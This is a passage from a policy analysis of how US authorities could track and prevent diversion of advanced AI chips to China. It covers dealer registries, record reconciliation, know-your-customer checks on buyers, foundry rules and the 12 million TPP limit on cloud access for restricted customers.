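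The usual remedy for splitting is to add up a firm's dealings over a year and combine them with those of other firms under the same owner. This works only if the registry has the real owners on record, and nominees can hide them. A lower threshold makes splitting more expensive, because the smuggler has to set up more companies. With a threshold of one million TPP a year, for example, a dealer would have to register once it handled its eighth H100 server in a year. This would exempt a shop that sells single cards to universities but cover almost anyone who could supply a large computing cluster.

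Some smuggling would still go undetected. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities and research institutions would amount to less than a million TPP if they were all H100s. Catching purchases that small would require registering a great many harmless firms, and the chips would add little to China's computing power.

Companies that only use chips could have a higher threshold than dealers, since they have no resale business through which chips can be diverted. A bank with 20 servers for its own use is a much less likely source of diversion than a reseller with the same number.

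### A license, a registration or a duty to keep records

The lightest option is to require firms to keep records but not to register with the government. This would cost honest firms little, because they already have invoices. But inspectors would have no list of firms to visit, and they would find many dealers only by tracing sales down from the manufacturer or after something had gone wrong.

To register, a firm would give its name, owners, addresses and warehouses, and update them when they change. Registration would be quick because the government would not vet the firm or vouch for its honesty, but customers may wrongly treat a registration number as a sign of government approval. A shell company could register just as easily, but it would have to name a person and a place, and lying about either would be an offense that is easier to prove than smuggling.

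Licensing lets the government examine a firm before it starts trading and revoke its license if it breaks the rules. The power to revoke is more useful. The initial examination may matter less than it seems, because ATF, which licenses gun dealers, rarely denies an application. Licensing also takes staff time away from compliance inspections, since ATF's investigators have to do both application visits and inspections. A chip agency with few inspectors could face the same problem.

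BIS might not be able to create a dealer's license on its own. Selling servers from Texas to Ohio is not an export, so requiring a license for it would probably take an act of Congress. Even the November rule may stretch the agency's powers. WilmerHale points out that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended its authority to cloud services, and then issued the rule even though the bill had not become law.

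The best starting point is probably compulsory registration, with a ban on supplying AI chips for resale to unregistered dealers. Similarly, gun wholesalers can ship only to licensed dealers. The ban would give the registry some force abroad, because even a reseller in Kuala Lumpur that could ignore a form from Washington could not easily do without Nvidia's distributors. If BIS struck a firm off the register, its suppliers would have to stop selling it chips for resale, which would have much the same effect as revoking a license. The government could later require the largest dealers to hold licenses as well.

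### What US rules already require

Part 762 of the EAR requires firms that take part in an export to keep the related contracts, invoices, letters and other papers, normally for five years. The period starts with the export or with any later reexport or diversion the firm knows about. Firms keep the papers themselves and must produce them when BIS asks.

Part 762 has weaknesses as a basis for inspecting dealers. It requires firms to keep whatever papers a transaction produces, but it doesn't require a standard record like a gun dealer's bound book. A firm can comply by filing an invoice that says "50 servers" without serial numbers. Part 762 may not cover domestic sales at all. Its five-year retention period may also be too short. A firm that exported H100s in early 2023 could throw away the papers in 2028, when many of the chips may still be working. A better rule for AI chips would make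 each owner keep the records until it has sold or scrapped the chips, and for five years after that.

Under the November rule, exporters that supply foreign data centers are now expected to keep evidence of how those data centers check their own customers. Some suppliers must also send BIS a monthly report under the new Section 743.10.

The monthly reports apply to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where AI chips now generally need a license. BIS waives the license if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided that the supplier reports the transaction. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), the report is due by the first business day of the following month and must give:

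- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the product's export control classification, down to the paragraph
- the product name and stock-keeping unit, which is the seller's code for that model
- the TPP
- the quantity
- the date of the transaction.

The list does not include serial numbers. An inspector with one of these reports would know, for example, that an American cloud company received 500 servers of a certain model in Johor in January, and could go and count them. But without serial numbers, the inspector could not tell whether they were the same servers. The company could have sold the originals and borrowed others for the day, or shown servers from a different order.

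The reports also cover the buyers BIS trusts most. Other buyers in the five countries need a license, so BIS learns about them from their applications. Elsewhere, BIS may receive neither an application nor a report. For example, a sale to a Japanese company in Japan ordinarily needs no license under the chip rules, although smugglers reportedly use Japan too.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 743.2 High performance computers* already requires reports after powerful computers are shipped to certain countries. Exporters also report some sales twice a year under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries on arms and sensitive technology, but the Bureau's *Part 743* exempts reexports from those reports. The new section also covers reexporters and firms that transfer chips within one of the five countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final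 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Singapore distributor that sells to an American company's local subsidiary may therefore have to report to Washington.

### Records at the firm or reports to the center

Gun dealers keep their own records, and ATF has to visit to read them. This protects buyers' privacy and costs the government very little until somebody needs the information. But nobody can compare two dealers' books without visiting both, and a dishonest dealer has time to rewrite the books before the inspector arrives.

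US law requires everyone who handles controlled drugs, from manufacturers to doctors, to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which oversees 1.7 million registrants. Manufacturers and distributors must also report their stocks, purchases and sales of the most tightly controlled drugs to a central database, the Automated Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS). DEA can use it to spot, without a site visit, a small-town pharmacy buying enough oxycodone for a city. Its headquarters sends field offices "targeting packages" based on the data to tell them whom to investigate.

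ARCOS was running throughout the opioid epidemic, in which more than 300,000 Americans died of overdoses between 2000 and 2017. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019), which covered fiscal 2010 to fiscal 2017, concluded that DEA had not used its data systems effectively to detect diversion.

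Much of the trouble was that the data came late. Some firms reported monthly and others quarterly, so DEA often had to wait a full year for a complete picture. An official told the reviewers that he could not prepare the targeting packages for 2017 until 2018, and that problems emerging in 2018 would not show up until 2019. An AI chip smuggler could set up a company, buy several hundred servers, ship them to China and close the company in less than a year.

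The database also had gaps. DEA had decided in the 1970s which drugs firms must report, and its list left out nine opioid compounds, including tramadol, which medical examiners in Florida detected in 949 overdose deaths. A chip registry would have the same problem if its product list fell behind Nvidia's catalog, which is another reason to define the threshold in TPP.

A second system shows more clearly what happens when nobody looks at the reports. Drug companies must tell DEA about suspicious orders, which are those of unusual size or frequency or those that depart from the customer's normal pattern. In 2008 DEA built a database for these reports. About 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had to report, but when the reviewers looked in 2017, the database held reports from only eight of them. The other companies had sent their reports to DEA's field offices, as the regulations required,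 and nobody had uploaded them. Staff at several field offices could not find the reports when the reviewers asked for them. One DEA manager called the database a "joke" and noted that field staff had no access to it until 2017.

The companies that reported suspicious orders had already done the difficult part by noticing that something was wrong. DEA lost the benefit because it had given no one the job of collecting the reports and acting on them. (Congress set new standards for suspicious-order reports in 2018.)

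More data might not have solved the problem. DEA sets the annual limit on how much oxycodone manufacturers may produce, so it already knew production was rising sharply. The 2013 limit was more than four times the 2002 limit, and DEA did not make a large cut until 2017.

Despite this record, central reporting suits AI chips better than the gun dealers' system. The chip trade has far fewer firms and transactions to follow than the drug trade, and a single missing shipment can be worth millions of dollars. DEA's experience shows that the agency should set one reporting deadline for everyone and hire analysts before the reports start to arrive. Firms can keep the contracts and letters, and inspectors can read them there when a report looks odd.

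### Proposals for a chip registry

Convergence Analysis described a registry in which manufacturers would register each high-end chip and owners would then report each transfer. The group expected the manufacturers' registration to be simple because so few companies would have to comply. It also considered security features built into the chips, but thought them hard to implement and probably possible to bypass.

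The transfer reports are harder to require. The United States had made American companies report transfers of certain goods, but the group found no precedent for making two foreign companies report a deal between themselves. BIS would have to expand the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which brings foreign-made goods under the EAR if they depend on US technology. It would also have to threaten to cut off firms that refuse to report. The group warned that allies would object to American overreach and surveillance. Section 743.10 has since created a partial precedent, limited to US-owned recipients in five countries.

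A worldwide registry would be useful first for new chips and would take several years to cover most of the computing power in use. Millions of chips are already in circulation, and a company that has smuggled some of them has no reason to declare them. Convergence Analysis thought a registry would probably reduce smuggling immediately, which seems optimistic.

Cost is a common objection to new duties like this. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, notes that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry, and offers four steps to keep compliance manageable. The registry itself should add only a modest burden. The server builder already has the serial numbers and could send them to the buyer in a file, which the buyer would pass on at the next sale. If a reseller of 1,000 H100 servers hired two clerks for this at $100,000 a year each, their salaries would be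 about 0.1 percent of the servers' $200 million cost. The share would be larger for a dealer who sells ten servers a year, so the government might provide free software for small firms.

The government's costs are a more serious problem. Convergence Analysis described BIS as severely underfunded and doubted that it could enforce a registry without more money, which only Congress can provide. An underfunded registry could easily end up like the DEA's database of suspicious orders.

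The firms worry more about confidentiality than about paperwork. A reseller's customer list is one of its main assets, because a supplier that saw it could sell to the customers directly. AI developers do not want rivals to know how many chips they have. A database showing the location of every large cluster would also be an attractive target for foreign spies. The government already receives similar information in license applications and can promise to keep the reports secret, but it cannot guarantee that nobody will hack the database.

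One way to reduce the risk is to report less. Each month a dealer could send the registry a cryptographic fingerprint of its books, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single entry. The code reveals nothing about the customers. When inspectors visit, they would check that the books still produce the same code. This would stop dealers from rewriting their records before a visit, as they can under the gun system. But nobody could compare a seller's records with a buyer's until an inspector had opened both, so the registry would be much less useful for spotting suspicious firms.

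Foreign governments have their own reasons to worry about an American database of their companies' computers. They could instead run national registries and share the data, as Malaysia's plans might allow. But it would be unwise to assume that they will always share it, since even American states do not always share data with a federal agency. The DEA depends on state databases for prescription information, and the states set their own conditions. Some wanted a search warrant, and Vermont refused law enforcement access altogether.

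The second-hand trade would make any registry hard to keep accurate. Owners sell old servers in mixed lots, repair shops swap faulty GPUs, and dealers break up servers for parts. After a few changes like these, the registry may list a server in one country while its GPUs are in another. Reporting every sale would also put buyers off old chips and so lower their resale value.

In many places, the registered owner of a car remains answerable for it until the sale is reported, which gives the seller a good reason to report it. A chip registry could likewise hold the last registered owner responsible for a missing server. It should record the serial numbers of the GPUs as well as the server's, so that a repair shop can report a swapped GPU without re-registering the whole machine. The duty could end when the chips are scrapped or become so outdated that BIS stops controlling them.

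### Reconciling 1,000 servers

Reconciliation means comparing a firm's recorded purchases, sales and stock with the items physically there. Suppose a reseller in Singapore starts with an empty warehouse and buys 1,000 servers, each with eight H100s. Its books show 900 sold, but an inspector counts only 60 in the warehouse, leaving 40 unaccounted for.

Servers that should be in stock: 1,000 − 900 = 100

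Servers missing: 100 − 60 = 40

The 40 missing servers contain 320 GPUs and are worth at least $8 million. The inspector can identify them from the 1,000 serial numbers on the server builder's invoice by crossing off the 900 that the reseller recorded as sold and the 60 in the warehouse, leaving the numbers of the missing servers.

The missing servers could be on a truck or at a repair shop, in which case a waybill or repair order should list their serial numbers. They may also have been stolen, but then the reseller would normally have reported the theft to the police and its insurer. If the reseller has none of these papers, it has probably sold the servers without recording the sale.

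The figure of 1,000 has to come from the builder. If the reseller had left the 40 servers out of its own purchase records, its books would show 960 bought, 900 sold and 60 in stock, and they would balance.

A more careful smuggler would invent a sale. Suppose the reseller adds an entry for 40 servers sold to Company D. Its books now show 940 sold and 60 left, which matches what is in the warehouse, so a stock count no longer reveals anything wrong. The inspector has to compare the reseller's sales with the buyers' own records.

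| Buyer | Sold, in the reseller's records | Received, in the buyer's records |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 400 | 400 |
| Company B | 300 | 300 |
| Company C | 200 | 200 |
| Company D | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 940 | 900 |

Company D may be a real business whose name the reseller has borrowed, or it may not exist. Either way, the sale is false and the 40 servers went somewhere else.

If the records stayed with the firms, as gun dealers' records do, the inspector would have to contact all four buyers, perhaps in four countries. With central reports, a computer could compare the two columns every month and flag Company D before anyone visited the warehouse. It would also flag some legitimate sales, such as one whose servers left the seller on January 30 and reached the buyer on February 3, so analysts would have to allow for delivery times.

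The comparison fails if Company D is part of the scheme. A shell company can report that it received 40 servers, and all the records will then agree. The inspector has to visit the data center where Company D claims to keep the servers and read the serial numbers. If Company D has rented 40 similar servers for the inspection, the numbers will not match. If it claims to have sold the servers to Company E, the inspector has to visit Company E and ask to see them.

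## Checking the buyer before a chip is sold

Before shipping anything, a seller can make a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which means finding out who the buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the servers. This can stop diversion earlier than a stock count, which may show that servers are missing only after they are already running in China.

Suppose a reseller in Tokyo receives an order from Company K, a new customer in Osaka, for 100 servers with eight H100s each, worth at least $20 million in total. Company K says it will train models that read medical scans. AI chips sold to Japan generally don't need a license, so the reseller may be the only one to look at this sale before the servers ship.

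### From the company register to the resale plans

The reseller first checks Company K's identity. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) recommends asking a new customer for its business license, website and line of business, and checking when it was incorporated. Company K sends a genuine extract from the company register showing that it was founded in May 2025, but a shell company would have one too. US prosecutors have charged two people with smuggling chips through ALX Solutions, a California company formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for those chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026). The reseller also searches the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the US government's lists of restricted parties, and finds no match, as expected for a company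 this new.

The next check is who owns the buyer, because ownership can determine whether the sale needs a license. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that its 2023 license requirement for buyers with an ultimate parent in a restricted country still applies, wherever the buyer is located. Some companies had come to doubt this because the AI Diffusion Rule moved part of the requirement to another section of the EAR in January 2025, and BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the new rule. According to the National Law Review (2026), BIS has now clarified that this decision covered only the rule's newer, country-based requirements. BIS also pointed companies to its procedure for disclosing their own violations, so it may expect some of them to find past sales that broke the rules.

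Company K's share register lists one owner, a holding company in Singapore. The Singapore register lists one shareholder, a local accountant. He may own the business or hold the shares as a nominee for someone else, and neither register would show which. Registers also contain little information about control. For example, Inspur's one-third stake in the parent of the server builder Aivres would probably not make Inspur the ultimate parent, but it could still give it influence.

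For the delivery address, the reseller has a letter from a data center near Tokyo confirming that Company K may operate there, but the purchase order sends the servers to a freight forwarder's warehouse in Yokohama. Company K says it will store them there until its room at the data center is ready. Buyers often do this, but the reseller's proof of delivery will then show only that the servers reached Yokohama. In Operation Gatekeeper, a US case against a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of chips, servers allegedly went to American warehouses, where workers put a fictitious brand on them and labeled them as adapters.

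The reseller then checks whether Company K can power and house the servers. 100 servers drawing up to 10 kilowatts each need about a megawatt, plus cooling. The data center confirms in a letter that it can run this type of server, but the letter covers the whole building, most of which other tenants may already be using. BIS advises suppliers to visit the site as well, or to send an independent auditor. When the reseller's engineer visits, she finds that Company K has leased a room with 200 kilowatts, enough for 20 servers. Company K says it has an option on more power next year.

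The reseller asks for an end-user certificate, in which Company K's director states that the company will use the chips to train medical models and will not allow any military-intelligence use. A smuggler would sign this too, although the false statement could help prosecutors later. The payment is more informative because the evidence comes from a bank rather than the buyer. Company K's deposit arrives from a Hong Kong trading company that is not named in the paperwork. One defendant who pleaded guilty in the Gatekeeper case received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. Checking the payment can still miss a more careful smuggler, who would first move the money to an account in Osaka.

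Finally, the reseller asks whether Company K will resell the servers. If it plans to, BIS recommends getting the next customer's name and address and a promise to pass the EAR's requirements on to that customer. A resale contract would support the answer, but contracts are easy to forge. Prosecutors say the people behind Janford Realtor, a Florida front company, wrote fake contracts that showed end users in Malaysia and Thailand. Company K ticks "own use", so there is no contract to ask for, but its purchasing manager has emailed to ask whether the warranty would transfer to a new owner.

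### Eleven red flags

In May 2025 BIS published 11 red flags for AI chips, in addition to its general list for all exports. The table applies them to Company K.

| Red flag | Company K |
|---|---|
| Received no AI chips before October 2022 | Yes, it is too new |
| Received some before then, and far more since | No |
| Has only a residential address, but orders more than a person could use | No |
| Has little online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language | Yes, the Japanese site describes a parts trader |
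| The installation address or the headquarters of the ultimate parent is unknown | Yes, the real owner is unclear |
| The recipient is in a business that does not need many AI chips, such as freight | Yes, the forwarder in Yokohama |
| Shares an address, or nearly, with a party on a US restricted list | No |
| The end user's address is not its own premises, but a law office or virtual office, for example | No |
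| The buyer's address is in a country that requires a license | No |
| The data center cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space | Partly, the room is too small |
| A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | No, the buyer says it will use the chips itself |

Company K raises four of the flags and arguably a fifth. Some are weak evidence on their own, because almost no AI start-up received chips before October 2022 and freight forwarders handle many legitimate shipments. The unknown owner is much more worrying. The payment from Hong Kong is not on the list, though Morrison Foerster tells banks to watch for payers who do not match the end user.

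Smugglers can also read the list of flags and prepare for it. The Chinese company that wanted 2,400 H100s had given its Malaysian shell a website and space in a working data center, which would have avoided two of the flags. BIS recommends its extra checks especially for buyers outside a group of mostly allied countries that includes Japan, so a smuggler might set up in Osaka rather than Kuala Lumpur.

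A seller that finds a red flag can still make the sale if it investigates and resolves the doubt. Otherwise, it has to ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a license. The Tokyo reseller asks Company K who is behind the Singapore holding company. Company K replies that its investors are confidential. BIS also treats a refusal to give the location of the parent's headquarters as a red flag, so the reseller now has more reason to doubt the buyer.

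### What counts as knowing

Several of the controls on AI chips apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of what will happen to the chips. The National Law Review notes that under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. If the Tokyo reseller ships the servers anyway and they end up in Shenzhen, it could be liable even though nobody told it they were going there. A seller also cannot protect itself by asking no questions, because BIS forbids companies to "self-blind" to avoid a license requirement.

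The standard is still hard to enforce. The EAR sets no threshold for a "high probability", and a seller with many signed certificates on file can argue that it thought the risk was low. Criminal cases are even harder to prove because they require a willful violation.

Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use if a foreign data center refuses to show, or cannot show, that it complies with the limit on serving restricted customers and the supplier does not resolve the problem before the sale. Company K's 800 GPUs come to about 12.7 million TPP, just over the limit, so the presumption could affect the Tokyo reseller if Company K turned out to be renting them out. A similar presumption for buyers who will not name their owners would close an obvious gap.

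*Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips* (Geraghty, 2026) argues that the law already required Nvidia to know its buyers, which supporters of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, have denied. Geraghty seems to be right about direct buyers, because a seller cannot tell whether it needs a license without knowing where the buyer's ultimate parent is based. The duty to look further down the supply chain was much vaguer before November 2026.

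### Checks at the foundry

A company can also get forbidden chips by designing its own and lying to the foundry about them. Foundries used to rely heavily on what the customer said about a chip's performance. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this did not work well. A contract could forbid the foundry to analyze the design file, and a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. BIS treated more than 50 billion transistors as a red flag, but a customer could order a chip with slightly fewer and have another company package it into something more powerful.

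In January 2025 BIS therefore began requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume, unless shown otherwise, that any logic chip made with an advanced process is a controlled AI chip. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the US chipmakers' trade group, the presumption can be overcome with a statement from a designer that BIS has approved or authorized, from a foundry outside the restricted countries, or from an approved packaging company. If the designer lacks that status, overcoming the presumption depends largely on whether the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, which the foundry and packaging company can check.

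BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla, and 24 approved packaging companies. Other designers from Taiwan and certain allied countries could count as "authorized" if they gave the foundry information about themselves. The foundry fills in a vetting form on each one and reports to BIS every quarter. One question on the form is whether any party seems to be overpaying.

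Authorized status was meant to be temporary. From April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for full approval to keep it, and could then have kept it for no more than 180 days. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to December 31, 2026.

The November 2026 rule then made the system stricter. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foundry generally can no longer rely on its own statement or the packaging company's if the designer is based, or has its ultimate parent, in China, another country that already needed a license, or one of the five newly added countries. The designer itself must be approved or authorized. The rule also affects some friendly countries. Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot become authorized, so the rule disrupts their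 business immediately unless BIS has already approved them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The foundry rule is stronger than the reseller's check because it relies less on the customer's word. A packaging company can count a chip's transistors, and BIS vets the approved designers itself. The Tokyo reseller has no list of approved buyers and cannot verify where a server will be in six months.

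### Conditions for H200s sold to China

Another set of conditions applies to the case-by-case licenses that BIS has offered since January 2026 for selling H200-class chips to China. These chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licenses for a Chinese company's subsidiaries elsewhere, so the company may have a better chance of getting H200s in China than abroad.

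According to the Federal Register (2026), the exporter must describe to BIS the recipient's KYC procedures and physical security, list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, and confirm that the chips are not for military use. If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the recipient will not pass models trained on the chips to users the license does not cover.

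Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application says. The laboratory can test a sample, which it chooses itself. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in any party to the deal. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

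These are good safeguards against a seller who misdescribes a chip, but the laboratory doesn't check the buyer. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of what exporters certify, by any method it thinks appropriate. But much of the information about the buyer still comes from the buyer, and the chips will be in a country where American officials have little access. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) warns that Chinese recipients can redirect the chips after import or hide the real users behind shell companies. BIS estimates that an export license application takes 29.7 minutes to submit, a figure that almost certainly leaves out the time needed to check a Chinese data center's customers.

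### A seller with a stake in the answer

The Tokyo reseller has a strong financial incentive to believe Company K. If its margin is 5 percent, the order is worth $1 million in gross profit. The person who reviews the file works for the reseller, and the salesperson probably gets a commission. An honest reseller may still turn the order down, but one that is short of cash may decide that the Japanese website is out of date.

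Turning the order down may also achieve little, because Company K can place it with a reseller in Nagoya the next day, now knowing which questions to expect.

Long chains make the problem worse. Suppose a distributor sells servers to a reseller, which sells them to a second reseller, which sells them to a smuggler, and each seller checks only its own customer. The distributor and the first reseller are selling to real businesses, so their checks find nothing wrong. Only the second reseller's check can catch the smuggler. If that check catches half of all smugglers, the whole chain catches half, however careful the other two sellers are.

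If the first reseller also checked the final buyer and had the same success rate, the two checks together could catch three-quarters. In practice they would catch fewer, because both resellers would probably read the same forged contract. The second check would help most if it used different evidence, such as a site visit.

### Making the checks count

One remedy is to write audit rights into sales contracts. Morrison Foerster recommends them for data center operators and their suppliers, together with a right to suspend or end the contract and a duty to cooperate with end-use checks. With such a clause, the Tokyo reseller could return six months after delivery and read the serial numbers. But the reseller has little reason to pay for the trip once it has the money, and the clause does not bind anyone who buys the servers from Company K. The clause would be more useful if it let the manufacturer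 or an independent auditor visit and required Company K to put the same terms in any resale contract.

Sellers could also be required to check buyers beyond their immediate customer. The November rule already requires this of suppliers to foreign data centers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers to information about a data center's customers. In hardware sales, resellers will also want to keep their customer lists from their suppliers, so an independent auditor could check the final buyer and tell the supplier only whether the buyer passed.

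BIS could also review sellers' past checks. Once a year, it might ask each seller for the complete files on a few randomly chosen sales, then see whether the seller noticed the red flags and what it did about them. This would take far fewer staff than visiting data centers, and sellers would write their files knowing that an official might read them. BIS could reach a foreign reseller through its American supplier, which would have to collect the reseller's files as a condition of selling to that reseller. The reviews would miss a well-forged file, but they would expose sellers who never really checked.

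The industry objects partly because of cost. If a full check of Company K, with a site visit and some legal work, costs $50,000 (an illustrative figure), that equals 0.25 percent of its order. For a university buying one server, the same check could raise the price by as much as 25 percent. Requiring the full check only above a certain volume would make sense, as long as sellers count each customer's total orders over the year.

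Chipmakers worry more about lost sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association says the industry earns about 70 percent of its revenue abroad and that US controls are driving customers to foreign suppliers. In its comments on the foundry rule, it complained that a foundry may need a packaging company's statement about the finished chip before shipping the wafer, when that chip does not yet exist. It asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, which it considers unlikely to be useful for AI training.

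The practical complaints look reasonable, and BIS could fix many of them without weakening the checks. The general warning about lost sales is less convincing for the most powerful AI chips, because Nvidia and AMD dominate the market and a buyer that dislikes their questions has few other suppliers. The warning is stronger for China, which is building its own chip industry. Tang and Tran note that tighter KYC conditions can give a country another reason to rely on its own computing power.

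None of these remedies stops Company K from taking its order to a seller in Nagoya. To prevent that, the Tokyo reseller would have to tell BIS about the order it refused, much as US drug distributors must report suspicious orders. Morrison Foerster sees growing expectations that intermediaries will recognize and perhaps report suspicious activity. A firm duty to report refused orders would be better, because BIS could then warn other sellers before one of them ships the servers.

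## Checking the customers of cloud providers

A reseller checks a buyer once, before shipping the servers. A cloud provider keeps the servers and sells access to them, so its customers can change every week. A lawful customer can also become an unlawful one without changing what it does. For example, if a Beijing company buys a Singapore start-up that rents 1,000 GPUs, the start-up immediately has a parent in a restricted country, but its cloud provider may not learn of the purchase for months.

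Some of these rentals are very large. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that the Chinese internet company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs at a Japanese cloud provider. The Shanghai customer for Indosat's 2,300 chips was INF Tech, a start-up that trains AI for finance and science. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years. Such rentals were legal when Tan wrote in May 2026, even in data centers inside the United States. Six months later, BIS restricted them in foreign data centers.

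### The limit of 12 million TPP

Under Section 744.24, which the rule of November 19, 2026, added to the EAR, a supplier needs a license if it knows that a foreign data center gives, or will give, restricted customers access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Restricted customers are companies that are headquartered in a restricted country or whose ultimate parent is. The rule also applies in allied countries and to data centers that American companies run abroad. There are no license exceptions, and BIS decides each application case by case.

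An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8). The 758th H100 therefore takes a data center over the limit. For AMD's rival chip, the MI325X, the National Law Review puts the number at 574.

Tencent's 15,000 B200s come to 540 million TPP, or 45 times the limit. INF Tech's chips come to about seven times the limit if they have the same TPP as a B200. Tan argues that 2,300 chips from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one, and suggests that BIS could examine only clusters big enough for frontier training. A rough calculation supports the point about training. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 758 H100s could train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in about 12 days, but would need about four years to train Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest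 2024 model.

The low limit makes more sense if the worry is about running models as well as training them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gives both as reasons for the rule. A military that already has a good model needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it. But a low limit also requires providers to look closely at many customers who are doing nothing of military interest.

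The limit applies to the computing power a customer can access, and the rule's text does not mention how long the customer uses it. Read literally, a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for one day exceeds the limit, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, although the second gets more than 300 times as many GPU-hours. A provider therefore has to track the peak number of chips each customer can use. Its monthly bills could hide a short peak because they usually add up hours.

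### Splitting a contract

A Shanghai company that wants 1,500 H100s might try to stay under the limit by renting 500 in Johor, 500 in Batam and 500 in Bangkok. Each site would provide 7.9 million TPP. But if the same provider has connected the three sites so that they share work, the rule treats them as linked data centers and adds them up:

3 × 500 × 15,832 = 23.7 million TPP

That is nearly twice the limit. The definition covers sites whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole", and the connection can be digital. It would cover most of what a large cloud provider sells as one service, because the provider moves customers' work between buildings.

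The company could instead rent 500 H100s from each of three unrelated providers. If nothing links the providers' sites, the text does not seem to require counting the GPUs together. Training one large model across three separate data centers is slow and awkward because the GPUs have to keep exchanging results. But the company could train three smaller models, or run the same finished model at each site, without much trouble.

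Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also points out that the rule does not clearly say whether to add together the computing power of several restricted customers who share a data center. Three unrelated Chinese companies with 300 H100s each would have 14.2 million TPP between them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the total for each customer group, which would leave each of these three below the limit. BIS should settle this. Adding the totals together would be safer, because otherwise a company could divide its order among three shell companies, and the provider would have to prove they were connected before the limit applied.

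The older control, from October 2023, on chips exported "for" a restricted company can apply to smaller amounts. BIS now says that this control covers chips for a data center where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. In a data center with 400 H100s, a Beijing company that rents 250 has only about 4 million TPP but 62.5 percent of the capacity, so a provider has to check both the amount and the share.

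### Changes after delivery

Suppose a Malaysian provider buys 2,000 H100s lawfully and rents them all to local banks. A year later two of the banks leave, and the provider offers 800 of the GPUs to a company in Shenzhen. No chip has moved, but under the November rule the new use counts as a transfer within Malaysia, so the provider needs a license before renting them out.

Suppliers that ship without a license must now tell the recipient in writing that the rules still apply after delivery. The notice costs almost nothing and could be quite useful to an inspector, since a provider that has received one can hardly claim later that it didn't know.

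The rule also covers customers of customers. If a Singapore company rents the GPUs to train a model for a company in Beijing, the provider is serving the Beijing company indirectly. Holland & Knight quotes a passage in which BIS extends this to customers "providing SI models to a D:5 company". (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which an executive order has substituted for "AI" in US government documents.) Read literally, that could cover a French developer that rents 1,000 H100s and sells chatbot access to one firm in Shanghai. BIS may not have intended that, but a cautious provider will have to ask its larger customers whom they sell to.

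BIS relies on chip suppliers to find out who a data center's users are. The supplier must obtain evidence of how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data center will not or cannot provide this evidence, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. Control matters as well as ownership because a Chinese investor with 30 percent of the shares and most of the board seats could run a customer without being its parent.

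A supplier has the most leverage over a cloud provider when the provider wants to buy chips, because the supplier can withhold the sale if its questions go unanswered. A provider that already has all the chips it needs can refuse to answer. But most providers will want newer chips within a few years, so few can keep refusing without putting those purchases at risk.

Providers that were already serving restricted customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, and applying by then is not enough. A provider that continues without a license may "face future export restrictions". If the Japanese provider was already serving Tencent on this scale in November, it has until February to obtain a license for a deal worth $1.2 billion. BIS has not said what volume counts as "significant", although WilmerHale thinks it means the 12 million limit.

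The deadline is tight for a small agency. Under case-by-case review, providers also have little idea what BIS will accept, and a provider with a seven-year contract may have to choose between breaking it and losing its supply of chips. A contractual right to suspend service would help with new customers, but existing customers have little reason to agree to it.

### The exception for recommender systems

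The limit does not apply to computing used only for a commercial recommender system, which chooses the products, posts or videos to show to each user. A system that generates text, images, video or software does not qualify. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS, with the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks the supplier made.

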